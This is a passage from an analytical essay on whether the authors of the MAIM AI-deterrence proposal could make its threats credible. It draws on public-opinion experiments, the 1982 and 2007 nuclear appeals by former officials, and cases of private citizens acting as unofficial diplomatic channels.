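These effects are much larger than the gap between the quiz winners and lottery winners in the Hawk/Dove experiment. The officials were professionals reading about their own field, and the think tanks that lost credibility were those known for their politics. But the officials were judging research on domestic policy, where they already knew which side each institute was on. It is harder to guess where they would have placed a safety charity, a technology investor and a defence contractor writing together politically.

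Experiments on security policy have mostly tested the public. *Armies and Influence* (Jost and Kertzer, 2024) found that Americans defer to people whose careers signal both expertise and good intentions. Experience in a widely respected institution helped even when it had little to do with the issue. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) found, in experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews, that senior officers could nudge opinion under certain conditions. Retirement makes little difference to this influence, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, which quotes the historian Richard Kohn comparing retired generals to "princes of the church". None of MAIM's three authors has that kind of background.

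*Credible Surrogates* (2026), by contrast, reports two experiments in which Americans read arguments for intervening abroad. They responded better to fictional advocates from fictional organisations than to real presidential candidates, but credentials and affiliations had little effect on their own. Describing an intervention in terms of security made people more supportive, and an advocate seemed somewhat more credible when the argument suited his or her background. Outsiders may therefore benefit more from not being politicians than from their credentials or affiliations.

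Public opinion affects deterrence mainly through audience costs. These experiments provide no evidence that a foreign government would notice such a shift in American opinion and find a threat more believable because of it.

### Two appeals from former officials

Two groups of eminent former American officials failed to persuade governments to adopt their proposals on nuclear weapons, which suggests that reputation alone is not enough. In 1982 McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith argued in *Foreign Affairs* that NATO should move towards a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In January 2007 George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world without nuclear weapons.

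| | No first use, 1982 | A world without nuclear weapons, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' former posts | National security adviser, ambassador to Moscow, defence secretary, chief arms negotiator | Two secretaries of state, a defence secretary, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee |
| What they wanted | NATO to give up a threat it relied on, after strengthening its conventional forces | A long-term goal, with practical steps towards it |
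| Response in Washington | The Reagan administration rejected it at once | Barack Obama adopted the goal in 2009 |
| Response in Moscow | A Soviet promise of no first use in June 1982 | A joint statement with Obama in April 2009 |
| What happened later | NATO kept the option, and Russia dropped its promise in 1993 | New START in 2010, but also new spending on nuclear weapons |

Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, attacked the 1982 no-first-use proposal in a speech almost immediately. Four prominent West Germans, including a former defence minister, replied in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs* that such a promise would make a conventional war in Europe more likely. Allies who lived beside the Soviet army wanted Moscow to keep fearing a nuclear response, regardless of how distinguished the proposal's backers were.

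Leonid Brezhnev's promise that June is less remarkable a success than it first looks, because the Soviet bloc had already proposed a mutual ban on first use in 1976. Western governments dismissed the promise as propaganda, with some reason. East German military records that became available after 1990 showed that Warsaw Pact forces had practised for early use of nuclear weapons.

McNamara's standing did weaken one threat, whereas anyone designing a deterrence regime would want to strengthen threats. When he revealed in 1983 that he had privately advised two presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, he gave Soviet readers evidence that NATO's main threat had been partly a bluff. A former defence secretary can weaken a threat more easily than he can strengthen one, because he knows what leaders said in private, but everyone expects a loyal former official to say that his country meant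 its threats.

The 2007 appeal did much better. Both main candidates in the 2008 US presidential election supported its goal, and Obama made it American policy in a speech in Prague in April 2009. Days earlier, he and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, had committed their countries to the same goal. That September, the United Nations Security Council endorsed it unanimously. On the scale used for the AI proposals, the idea went all the way from a newspaper article to a policy that a rival state recognised.

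The practical results were smaller. Governments accepted the distant goal but carried on with most of what they were doing. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but the previous treaty was about to expire and both governments had wanted a replacement before Obama took office. The Senate never ratified the test-ban treaty that the four had asked for. To win votes for New START, Obama agreed to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the factories and laboratories that maintain American warheads. The four had themselves called for more laboratory funding in January 2010.

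The two groups had similar standing, so standing can't explain why their appeals fared so differently. The content of the appeals probably matters more. In 2007 a leader could endorse the goal without giving up any weapons, while in 1982 NATO would have had to abandon part of its defence plan. Obama also wanted a new nuclear policy, whereas Reagan did not want the change proposed in 1982. Two of the four authors in 2007 had served Republican presidents as secretary of state, which made the goal safer for a Democrat to adopt.

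Both appeals urged restraint, so neither tests whether eminent people can make a threat believable. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who did try to promote a threat. After the Second World War Russell, then one of the best-known intellectuals alive, argued for using the American nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union while it lasted. Scholars still disagree about whether he wanted a war or only the threat of one. Harry Truman's government adopted neither idea, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

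### Authors as unofficial voices

A rival may suspect that a well-connected author is passing on what officials think but can't say. Governments do sometimes speak through private citizens. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson's administration used Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, to send proposals to North Vietnam through two French intermediaries. American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily just as the intermediaries were due to travel there, so North Vietnam's leaders had to interpret the bombing as well as the proposals. The effort failed that October.

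Kissinger kept this unusual status all his life. In July 2023, aged 100, he met Xi Jinping in Beijing. He also met China's defence minister, who had refused to meet the US defence secretary. US officials pointed out that Kissinger was a private citizen. His hosts presumably knew that, but expected him to tell American officials what he had heard. Schmidt wrote two books with him and has some of the same access, though he has never held a post like secretary of state.

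Rivals can also mistake an unofficial message for an official one. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet intelligence officer, Aleksandr Feklisov, had lunch with John Scali, an American television correspondent. Scali reported an offer to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, and officials in Washington took it for a message from the Kremlin. Scali and Feklisov each remembered the other proposing the deal, and the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali later found in Soviet records that Moscow had not authorised any such offer.

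Some Chinese readers seem to see Schmidt as close to the state. In June 2026 a video of him criticising Chinese open-source AI trended on Chinese social media. *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, quotes him as saying that he "and other members of the government" had worked hard to keep AI chips out of China. The phrase may be loose wording by Schmidt or the translator, but people who read the report would still have been told that he had been part of the government that imposed the restrictions.

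Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Washington has a secret plan to sabotage dangerous Chinese AI projects. It also thinks that someone like Schmidt would be twice as likely to publish a strategy of sabotage if such a plan existed. If the strategy is then published, Beijing should raise its estimate to 33 per cent. In the mobilisation game, any chance of retaliation above one in four was enough to deter, so in principle an author's connections could determine whether a published strategy deters.

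But Washington might have a plan and not carry it out. If Beijing thinks that Washington would carry out its plan only 60 per cent of the time, the chance of sabotage rises from 12 to 20 per cent, which is still too low to deter in that game. A rival can learn little from an author's connections about whether a plan would be carried out, because even the officials who wrote it may not know whether a president would approve it.

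Outsiders are useful to a government because it can let them float an idea, watch the reaction and easily disown it. For the same reason, the idea does not bind the government. In July 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a Chinese general who taught at a military university, told foreign journalists that China would have to use nuclear weapons if the United States attacked its territory in a war over Taiwan. He said that this was his personal view, and within days China's foreign minister repeated that China would never use nuclear weapons first. American officials may have worried a little more afterwards, but they could not have said what China had threatened. Zhu was a serving officer, and MAIM's authors have less official standing than he did.

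Deniability also prevents common knowledge. If Beijing privately decides that Schmidt speaks for Washington and slows a project, American officials who never thought of him as their spokesman will not know why, just as they would not know if Beijing had slowed it because a spy found a secret order.

A rival that does treat an author as an unofficial voice must also decide which of his statements to believe. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Schmidt called for the United States and China to work together on safety. The following month, in a *New York Times* essay with Selina Xu, he urged Silicon Valley to worry less about superhuman AI and more about putting existing tools to use, as China was doing. In 2026 he regretted that the chip restrictions were failing and that Chinese open-source models were outside American control. Each position is defensible, and Schmidt may hold all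 of them, but a Chinese official could not work out Washington's red line from these statements.
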